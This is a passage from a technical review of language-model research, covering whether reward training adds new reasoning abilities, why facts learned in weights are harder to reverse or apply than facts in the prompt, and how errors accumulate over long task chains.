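To look more closely at what reward training had changed, Zhang and colleagues ran the base model and the trained model side by side on the same text. At each step, they used the trained model's first choice if the two models disagreed on the most probable next token, and otherwise sampled a token from the base model. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model.

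On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, reward training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model with borrowed tokens reached 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of that gain. Three pairs of models gave similar results on an easier test.

This seems to favour the view that training makes only small changes to a capable model, but a few changed tokens can depend on a lot of learning. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is some 250 borrowed tokens per answer, and each one affects all the text after it. The program also had to run the trained model at every step to find where its choice of token differed. Similarly, a chess master might improve a weaker player's game by replacing only a few moves, but choosing those moves takes a master's skill.

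The researchers then tried to get the same effect without the trained model:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model with a rule that inserts "Wait" | 4.5% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model wrote "Wait" almost six times per answer, usually before checking its work, while the base model hardly ever wrote it. But inserting the word with a simple rule cut accuracy by more than half. Most of the borrowed tokens only changed the wording, and only a few were signs of reflection. Reward training had apparently taught the model when to stop and check, which the rule could not reproduce.

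Another experiment tested whether reward training only makes already probable answers more probable. The researchers used a sampling method that favours texts the base model already gives high probability. This method improved accuracy on the easier test by two to four points, but gave no consistent gain on AIME. It may have been at a disadvantage on long answers, because all methods had a limit of 8,192 tokens. Still, reward training seems to do more than raise the probability of answers that were already probable.

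In a larger run with hundreds of attempts per problem, the trained model lost its lead, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, but the combination kept improving.

| Problems solved within | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

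At 256 attempts, the combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. The result suggests that the trained model's choices were useful for more problems than its own coverage indicated, and that its loss of variety had hidden this. As Zhang and colleagues also caution, the result does not prove that training created solutions the base model could never have found.

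### Better steps and longer solutions

A model can gain a useful ability even if training improves only skills it already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains this with arithmetic. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, the model solves the problem about 17% of the time.

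To test this, the researchers invented four systems of symbols with their own rules. In one of them, three letters stand for the positions of three wheels, and combining two sets adds the positions wheel by wheel, starting again at A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They used reward training on single operations only, then tested models from three families on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable, defined as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on the newly solvable problems was about 60%.

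Wang and colleagues call this a new capability. But if the base model solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts, it has about a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and it would probably succeed at least once in a thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues could argue from the same result that training made an existing solution more likely. The two groups agree that the model already succeeded on the steps before training, but disagree about whether a solution that almost never appears counts as an ability.

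The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously mastered, while the Qwen models mostly kept their earlier abilities.

*TimeThink* (2026) claims more direct evidence that models learn to combine skills. Its models answer questions about series of measurements over time. Reward training improved accuracy by 10 points on the separate skills but by 18 points on one group of questions that combined them. According to the paper, better separate skills could not have produced the larger gain on their own. That inference is wrong, because the accuracies of the separate skills multiply. If a question needs two skills and each rises from 80% to 90% accuracy, accuracy on the question rises from 64% to 81%, a gain of 17 points. Better evidence in the paper is that a second group of combinations, which supervised fine-tuning had already demonstrated, gained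 only 4 points even though the separate skills improved equally.

*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined into one, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after reward training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, accuracy was 78%, compared with 58%. Practice at combining problems therefore helped with longer chains. But these figures are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the models could solve any of the longer chains before this training.

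### When the model has every part but no solution

Training a model on single operations does not always teach it to combine them. Qu (2026, *Primitives and Paths*) used two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, so 47210 becomes 72104. The other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 72104 becomes 02104. Qu first taught three small models both operations by supervised fine-tuning. The models could then perform either one almost perfectly, but none completed a mixed sequence of two to four operations in 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems.

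Qu then gave each model the same reward training on mixed sequences. Other copies were given 100 or 300 worked examples of such sequences before the reward training. The table shows accuracy before and after reward training.

| Earlier supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Plus 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
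| Plus 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Without mixed examples, two of the models learned nothing from rewards, because a batch in which every attempt fails provides no signal. Reward training did work for Gemma, raising its accuracy on the test problems to almost half. Qu checked Gemma's records and found that before reward training it had solved only 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, or roughly one problem per 20,000 attempts.

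Other experiments also found that models need some experience of combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reward training enabled models to solve chains of three to five parts, but only when their earlier supervised training had included two-part problems. Models without that experience did not improve, even though they had all the separate skills. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which rewards alone taught models to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) used tasks such as inserting an item into a list. Practice on single operations often improved performance on those operations but did not reliably help with compound tasks.

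*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) left a third of the basic operations out of reward training, and practice on the other operations did not make up for the omission. Adding solutions that combined the missing operations helped with longer problems, while adding the operations back one at a time helped little.

These results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' if the models had different weaknesses. In the invented symbol systems, the models probably already knew how to work through a long expression but made too many mistakes along the way, so more accurate steps would help. Qu's models made almost no mistakes on single operations but had not learned to combine them, which more accurate steps would not fix.

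Qu suggests replacing the general question with measurements, made before training, of how often the model completes the whole task and how reliably it performs each part. If it sometimes completes the task, reward training should make it do so more often. If it can do the parts but never the whole, it needs examples of combining them, or easier problems to start with. If it can't do some of the parts, it needs further supervised training first.

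The second measurement can mislead. Some of Qu's models, which learned the digit-changing operation only from mixed examples, failed almost every test of that operation alone but used it correctly within longer solutions. Qu concedes that the experiments have not yet shown that testing the parts gives better predictions than whole-task success alone.

### Solving problems with a little help

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to avoid batches in which every attempt fails. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. They then chose a few problems near the limit of its ability, had a teacher model write solutions to them, and trained the model on those solutions. Next, they trained it with rewards on problems hard enough to be useful but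 not so hard that every attempt failed. They repeated the whole process three times.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised coverage at 256 attempts by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reward training lowered it by half a point. The base models failed on 538 problems, counting a problem once for each model that missed it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before.

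The gain does not come from rewards alone. Each round also used 20 to 43 teacher solutions, for a total of 60 to 103 per model. That is very few, but Qu's experiment shows that a hundred examples can have a large effect. Cai and colleagues compared their method with the base model and with ordinary reward training, but not with a model trained only on the teacher's solutions. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning as a whole can expand coverage, as Yue and colleagues had already found for distillation, and that very few teacher solutions may be enough.

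The base models' measured limits in this experiment may also be too low. Cai and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12% of the 2025 ones within 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested the base version of Qwen3-8B on the AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, and it solved 68%. The groups may not have used the same version, but the difference is so large that the test settings probably explain much of it. A model can fail because its answer is cut short or in the wrong format, and training that fixes this will appear to expand its abilities. Ordinary reward training also raised this model's coverage on all three of Cai and colleagues' tests, and it did better than the curriculum on the 2025 problems.

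### What repeated attempts can show

If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate is probably below 1.2% but may not be zero. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 failed attempts in a row. No number of failures can show that a solution is impossible, because a model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every text some probability, however small. Finding a solution after an enormous number of attempts is also weak evidence of ability, since random typing would eventually produce one too.

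Guessing becomes a serious problem long before that. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. Models that give more varied answers have more chances to be right by luck. In sixteen attempts at a problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave 9.4 different answers on average, compared with 8.0 for the trained model. Part of the base model's success at high numbers of attempts may therefore be luck, even though Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning in most of the cases they read.

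Coverage also helps little if the user cannot recognise the right answer. A programmer with good tests can run 256 attempts and keep the one that passes, but a customer who asks for legal advice gets one answer. For that customer, a model whose chance of being right rises from 0.2% to 60% has in practice gained a new ability.

Most of these experiments also used small models and short training. Zhang and colleagues used a version trained for 460 steps, Qu trained for 150, and Wang and colleagues trained for 100. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400. If rare successes build on one another, a few hundred steps may be too few to reach the most interesting changes. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reward training expanded coverage.

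A better experiment would start from Qu's proposal to measure the base model and record predictions before training begins. The problems should be new to the model, and a program should check every step so that guesses do not count. The base model should get tens of thousands of attempts at each problem and the best prompt the researchers can find, including worked examples. Yue and colleagues left examples out to keep the comparison equal, but if a prompt alone can produce a solution, the base model already had the ability.

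The researchers would then train one copy on single steps, another on whole problems, and a third on whole problems after a few worked examples. A fourth copy would get only the worked examples. They would test all four on problems longer than any in training. If success on whole problems rises only as much as the improvement in single steps predicts, training has improved existing skills. The strongest evidence for a new skill would be a copy that already performed the steps reliably, got no worked examples, and went from no successes in tens of thousands of attempts to solving most of the longer problems. Gemma's result in Qu's experiment comes closest so far, but training there had a few rare successes to build on.

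## Is a fact in the weights as usable as the same fact in the prompt?

Suppose the shop fine-tunes its assistant on the sentence "Sale goods can be returned for 10 days." The assistant may answer "How long do customers have to return sale goods?" but fail on "Which goods have a 10-day limit?" It would easily answer both questions if the same sentence were in its prompt.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that always put the name first and 30 that always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

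| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers gave the model a description from the first group, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Larger datasets and other model sizes didn't help. The researchers also added other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed, but this didn't help either. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference.

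The researchers also found signs of the problem in facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid revealing personal information.

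Not every sentence has a valid reverse. "Rex is a dog", for example, does not make Rex the answer to "Which animal is a dog?" *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore limits the term "reversal curse" to relations with a proper inverse, such as "mother of" and "child of". The celebrity test meets this condition because each description fits only one person.

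The training loss helps explain the failure. For the sentence "A is B", it is

$$-\log p_\theta(A) - \log p_\theta(\text{is } B \mid A)$$

The reverse question depends on $p_\theta(A \mid B \text{ is})$, which does not appear in this loss, so training can raise it only as a side effect. When the sentence is in the prompt, the network can find B and copy the name next to it without having stored the link in either direction.

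### The same text by two routes

Berglund and colleagues looked at prompts only briefly. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two routes by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on each dataset and, separately, pasting the same dataset into the model's context. For the largest datasets they included only an eighth of the documents in the context, because the model handled longer contexts poorly.

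Besides the celebrities, they used invented words to prevent the model from relying on pretraining. One dataset had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and they tested whether the model preferred "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the opposite. Another had 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", from which the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. It kept real-world relationships, such as dogs being mammals and mammals being warm-blooded, but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words.

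With the celebrity dataset in context, the model reversed the facts almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero on the multiple-choice test, worse than guessing. It always chose names that had appeared at the end of a training sentence, and the correct names never appeared there. In-context learning also did much better on the deductions and somewhat better on the nonsense comparisons. In the large dataset, it had a small advantage even on reworded facts from the training text.

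There were several exceptions:

- Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals in the large dataset. The researchers suggest that related facts offered another route to the answer. A model that has learned that eagles have wings may guess that they are birds without reversing "birds include eagles".
- When the training text gave only a new category's parent and the model had to infer everything else, both routes did badly.
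- A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on deductions in context than after fine-tuning.
- Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense made in-context learning much less accurate. Unfamiliar words seem to make a long context harder to use, so these tests may understate how well it works with ordinary text.

The researchers then used in-context learning to improve the training data. A model rephrased and reversed individual sentences. It also read the whole dataset and wrote down what followed from each document. The researchers fine-tuned on this text together with the original. The fine-tuned model often matched or beat in-context learning, and it didn't have to read the dataset for every question. The method is useful in practice, but on reversals the added text could include the test sentences themselves, in which case the model no longer had to work out the reversal.

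### Patterns that fine-tuning learns better

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning worked better on a different kind of task, learning the grammar of an artificial language from examples. In one language, a building block could be either "3 1" or "1 2 3", and further rules combined the blocks into larger ones. The researchers used the same strings for fine-tuning and in the prompt, with no instructions.

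The test measured whether a model assigned higher probability to valid strings than to invalid ones, which were made by changing one token in a valid string so that it broke the grammar. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a lower loss than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing would score 0.5.

All 18 fine-tuned models scored above 0.99 with enough examples, such as 512. The in-context comparison used at most 32 examples because of the shorter context windows, and the averages for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning also usually scored higher when both methods used the same number of examples, though the difference was small for a few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

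Fine-tuning also went over the same examples up to 50 times, while repeating examples in the prompt made in-context learning worse. In-context learning was more sensitive than fine-tuning to which tokens the language used, and did worst with tokens the model had hardly seen in pretraining.

The advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five of the grammar's rules, and both methods did well only on the language closest to the original. On a test with ordinary English sentences, fine-tuning generalised better to new material, but they suspect some models had seen the test data in pretraining. None of the models had more than 13 billion weights, and none had been trained to follow instructions.

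These results are compatible with those of Lampinen and colleagues because the tests measure different things. Every string in the artificial language follows the grammar, so each one trains the model on exactly the skill being tested. A sentence about Daphne Barrington trains the model to go from her name to her film, but the test requires the reverse. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a preliminary experiment with an invented operation on formulas. In-context learning did better with few examples, but fine-tuning kept improving as they added more.

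A model can learn differently from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning, even when both methods are equally accurate. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026), models had to sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two groups, labelled "Baz" and "Rud". A straight line separated the groups when all the pairs were plotted on a grid. With up to 200 examples of each group, Llama3-8B learned about equally fast either way.

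In context, however, the model tended to judge pairs by which number was larger, presumably because of its pretraining. If the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, it gave every new pair the next label in the sequence, regardless of the numbers. Fine-tuning produced weaker biases of this kind. But inside the fine-tuned network, the pairs collapsed into two clusters, one for each label, while in-context learning kept more information about the individual numbers. LoRA reduced the collapse without removing it. The researchers suggest that discarding this information could explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises worse from few examples. They did not test this on facts, where a later question may depend on a detail that was irrelevant in training.

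### Twenty facts, one after another

A company that trains new facts into its assistant will want to do so repeatedly. In the experiment by Dennis and colleagues described earlier, each round of training started afresh and used the whole history. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested the harder case, in which each update starts from weights that earlier updates have changed.

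In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on twenty invented facts, one after another. A new LoRA was trained for each fact and merged into the weights before the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In the repeated-statement condition, the training data gave the same sentence in two formats. In the varied condition, it consisted of 24 examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences and contrasts with what people normally believe.

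The researchers asked new questions about each fact and marked the answers in two ways. For example, they asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict marking, the answer had to conclude that the container would melt, while lenient marking also accepted an answer that only stated the fact about Zorvathine.

After training on repeated statements of a single fact, a model could often recite the fact without being able to use it. Right after training, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones with repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher with varied examples. Eight times as much repetition did not consistently improve results on the harder questions. Training on 24 varied prompts that only asked the model to recall or restate the fact cut the difference from 27.4 points to 5.4, even though the prompts included no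 worked examples of applying it.

After adding the twentieth fact, the researchers retested the model on the first nineteen. The table gives strict accuracy, averaged over three runs. In the distillation rows, the teacher was the same model with the new fact in its prompt.

| How the model learned each fact | Accuracy on the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on repeated statements | 1% |
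| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, weighted by the teacher's probabilities | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, weighted by the student's probabilities | 31% |
| Supervised training on varied examples | 46% |

A second set of facts gave a similar result, with 2.9% for repeated statements and 36.8% for varied examples. The researchers also tried to keep the LoRA updates from interfering with one another by pushing each into a different part of the weight space. This reduced the overlap between updates but barely changed accuracy.

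A fact in the prompt still worked better than one in the weights. The original model scored 91% with the fact in its prompt, but the marking was lenient, so that figure cannot be compared with those in the table. In a more comparable test, the researchers put twenty other invented facts in the prompt, asked only questions that required using them, and marked the answers strictly. The original model scored 83.3%, and the model that had been through twenty rounds of varied training scored 73.9%. The trained model scored about 46% on the same types of question about facts in its weights. The 28-point difference between the trained model's two scores is approximate because the facts were different.

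The fall from 83.3% to 73.9% also suggests that the updates did some general damage. The model's score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

### The facts that came later

O'Neill and colleagues then asked whether a fact survives because of how the model learned it or because of what the model learned afterwards. They trained models on one fact and then ten others, varying the training method separately for the first fact and the later ten.

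| | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact as repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact as varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The table shows strict accuracy on the original fact. Accuracy did not clearly depend on how the model had learned that fact, but using varied examples to teach the later facts raised accuracy by nearly 38 points. So a company could train a fact carefully and still lose it in a later update that teaches new facts without varied examples.

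Part of the effect may come from how much the weights changed. Training repeatedly on one sentence changed them more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes generally cause more forgetting. The study did not control for this difference.

Some of the forgotten facts seem to have left a trace in the model. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to a standard sentence stating each fact. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, yet the sentence typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. More than two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. The model often seemed to be answering with a newer fact because the older one had become harder to reach. However, a raised probability for one sentence is indirect evidence, and the researchers did not show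 that the forgotten facts could be recovered.

### Letting the model recall before it answers

If a fact is in the weights but hard to use, a model might do better by first writing it down. The fact would then be in its context, where reversal and deduction are easy. This is consistent with the rule that a chain cannot add outside information, because the weights already contain the fact.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested the idea with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first fine-tuned the model on invented facts about categories, much like those in the 2025 study. They then trained it on a few examples of useful reasoning, written by a separate model, that included recalling related facts, self-questioning and checking candidate answers. Finally, they trained it on about a thousand questions, rewarding correct answers.

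On deductions that combined two facts, the model did about as well as with the whole dataset in its context. The skill also carried over to a second set of invented categories, whose facts the model had learned by ordinary fine-tuning with no reasoning practice. Adding inferences to the training data for the first set, as in the 2025 method, gave no measurable improvement on the second. The models without a chain of thought also got reward training, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

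Chaining helped much less with reversals that had no other route to the answer. On the celebrity dataset, ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model sometimes succeeded, but was far less accurate than in-context learning.

In one successful example, the model was asked who had swum with a mythical Kraken. It named one celebrity after another, wrote down what each was known for and moved on if the description didn't match. This turned a reverse question into a series of forward ones. The method works only if the model produces the right name, and the model often made mistakes when checking. The researchers had also trained it to produce random names from the dataset, so that every name would have some chance of coming up.

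Guess-and-check takes more tokens as the number of candidates grows. At 30 tokens per person, checking all 120 celebrities takes 3,600 tokens, and checking a million people takes 30 million. A model with the relevant sentence in its prompt can answer immediately.

### Training in the missing direction

Researchers in several 2026 studies have looked for a training method that makes the search unnecessary. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first separated two possible causes of these failures, that models don't understand inverse relations and that they depend on word order. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented family relations.

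Suppose the training text contains "Adam is the father of Ben." To answer "Who is the son of Adam?", the model has to know that "son" is the inverse of "father", but it still goes from Adam to Ben, as in training. "Who is the father of Ben?" uses the original relation but requires going from Ben to Adam. Under good conditions, the models answered more than 95% of the first kind of question correctly but did much worse on the second. They had therefore learned what the relations meant, and failed because the order was reversed.

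When the training text gave people's names and jobs in both orders, the difference almost disappeared. It was also nearly absent in a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting words from left to right. That experiment was limited, and the researchers treat its result only as a rough indication.

Changing the training objective can help without changing the text. An early method, from *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), raised accuracy on a reversal task by about 70 points. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined what models learn from two such methods. In one, a model fills in hidden words using the words on both sides. In the other, an ordinary left-to-right model is given a sentence with words hidden and has to write out the full sentence. Models trained with ordinary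 next-token prediction scored close to zero on all the tests.

| Reversal accuracy | Filling in hidden words | Writing out the full sentence | Either method, with A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, the researchers never hid the A in "A is B", so the model never had to predict it from B, and both methods failed completely. Their success in the other tests came from practice at predicting A from B for each fact, a direction that next-token training leaves out.

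The trained networks' activity for a fact and its reverse differed about as much as their activity for two separate facts. The researchers also looked for a fixed shift from one to the other. For the left-to-right model, a simple classifier could not distinguish the shift between a fact and its reverse from the shift between unrelated facts. The networks seem to have stored each fact twice, once in each direction, although these tests could have missed a more complicated link between the two.

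In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the ordinary training objective and never trained on the reversed facts. They added statements that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and proved that this can be enough for a simplified one-layer transformer to infer the reversed facts.

A two-by-two matrix gives the idea. Let the columns stand for the person in the question, Alice or Bob, and the rows for the person in the answer. The fact that Alice's husband is Bob puts a 1 in the bottom left corner. The reverse fact belongs in the top right, where training has put no direct requirement, so call that entry $x$:

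$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The right-hand matrix includes the identity statements, which put a 1 in the other two corners. In the simplified transformer, training tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours matrices with a simple structure. For the left-hand matrix, the norm is $1 + |x|$, which is smallest when $x = 0$, so the model does not learn the reverse. For the right-hand matrix, with $x$ between 0 and 1, the norm is $\sqrt{4 + (1-x)^2}$, which is smallest when $x = 1$, so the model does learn the reverse.

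The method worked less well on real models. With Llama-3.2-1B and 100 invented couples, the plain identity statements did not work. The researchers had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each original fact six times. Accuracy on the reversed questions then rose from about zero to about 50%. It was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but only 10% for names three tokens long. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. The result depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small; accuracy was 55% at a weight decay of 0.30 and 12% at 0.15.

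This fits what Coda-Forno and colleagues found, since the new sentence makes the model predict "Alice" after a question about a wife. But the reverse fact never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer part of the connection.

### Data, objective or storage

A general lack of reversed sentences in the training data is probably not the only cause. In the simple-symbol test by Coda-Forno and colleagues, the training data contained 39,800 of the 40,000 possible statements, counting both directions, and left out only the reverses of 200 facts. The model trained on next-token prediction still failed on those 200. Training on thousands of other facts in both directions had not taught it a general rule for reversing them.

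Performance seems to depend on whether the model gets practice in the tested direction for each fact. Either extra text or a different training objective can provide that practice, so experiments that change either one appear to find the cause. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train the same starting network on the same facts, vary only the order of the text and the objective, and keep the changes to the weights equally large. The published comparisons don't meet all these conditions. For the celebrities, for example, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared a 340-million-weight model, trained to fill in missing words, to a left-to-right model more than ten times its size.

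Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that transformers trained on next-token prediction store facts as rigid links from a cue to an answer. To test this, researchers could teach a model a fact in both directions and then change it in only one. For example, they might first teach it that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, then train it on the statement that she directed *The Glass Harbour* instead, always with her name first, and ask who directed *The Glass Harbour*. If the model answers correctly, the two directions share something in the weights, and better data or a better objective may be enough to close the gap. If it fails, but answers correctly after first writing down the facts it has learned about her, then the new fact is in the weights and the reverse link has to be trained separately. In that case, a company that trains facts into its model would have to update each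 fact in every direction customers might ask about it.

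## How far can a chain run before errors stop it?

A longer chain gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, then $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. The chance of success falls to $s$ after about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 80% | Steps until success falls to 50% | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
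|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 | practically zero |
| 99% | 22 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 | 90% |

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used a similar calculation to argue that models writing one token at a time were doomed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from it. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of short questions, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer.

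The formula underestimates the chance of success when the model can check its work. Suppose a test catches nine out of ten mistakes, and the model retries the step whenever it does. With 99% accuracy per attempt, only about one step in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed, so the chance of success falls to one half after nearly 690 steps instead of 69. Software tests work roughly like this. Retrying doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time, or if it can't undo the step, for example because it has already emailed a customer.

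The formula can also be too optimistic, because one mistake may make the next more likely.

### A running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a plan they are given. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" were 12 and "chair" were −30, the total would go to 12 and then to −18. The prompt supplied both the plan and the knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

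Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without writing any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first turn.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so the length of the context was part of the problem. Length barely affected models with more than 200 billion weights. But the models, including the largest, did worse the more errors the history contained.

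Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce likely continuations. In the Bayesian account of prompts, a page of wrong sums is evidence that the writer is bad at sums, so a good predictor should give more probability to further wrong answers.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. With their trained reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reward training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern, or they may have worked out each turn afresh because the scaffold removed their earlier reasoning from the context. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

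In another test, the researchers gave each model a list of words all at once and looked for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four words without writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100.

| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

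If mistakes were independent, GPT-5 would be making about one mistake every 10,000 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro one every 540. These are 2025 models, and the task is artificial. A few lines of code would solve it, and because numbers can be added in any order, it does not require a long sequence of dependent steps. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one where agents shop on a simulated website.

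### Keeping the prompt out of the context

If old text in the context causes errors, a scaffold can try to show the model less of it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep even the user's prompt outside. Their scaffold works as follows:

1. It starts a Python session and stores the whole prompt there as a variable. The model sees only a description, such as the prompt's length and its first few words.
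2. The model writes code to inspect the prompt. The code can print a passage, search for a word, split the text into parts or call a model on any part.
3. The scaffold runs the code and keeps the results as variables. It adds the code and a short excerpt of any printed output to the model's context.
4. The model writes more code, and the cycle repeats until it stores an answer in a variable called `Final`, which the scaffold returns to the user.

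Suppose a shop wants to know how many of 10,000 customer messages complain about late delivery. At 100 tokens each, the messages total a million tokens. The model can write a loop that splits them into 100 batches, counts the complaints in each batch with a fresh model call, and adds up the results. No single call reads more than about 10,000 tokens of messages, and the main model reads almost none. In many other scaffolds, the main model has to write each request itself, which would be impractical for thousands of calls.

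The main experiments used GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, an open model. In the GPT-5 runs, the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the calls. With one level of calls, the helpers are ordinary models. With two or more, a helper has its own Python session and can call further helpers. The questions in the four tests were about code repositories, a collection of 1,000 documents, a list in which nearly every line mattered, and pairs of lines from such a list.

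| Score | Code | Documents | Every line | Pairs of lines |
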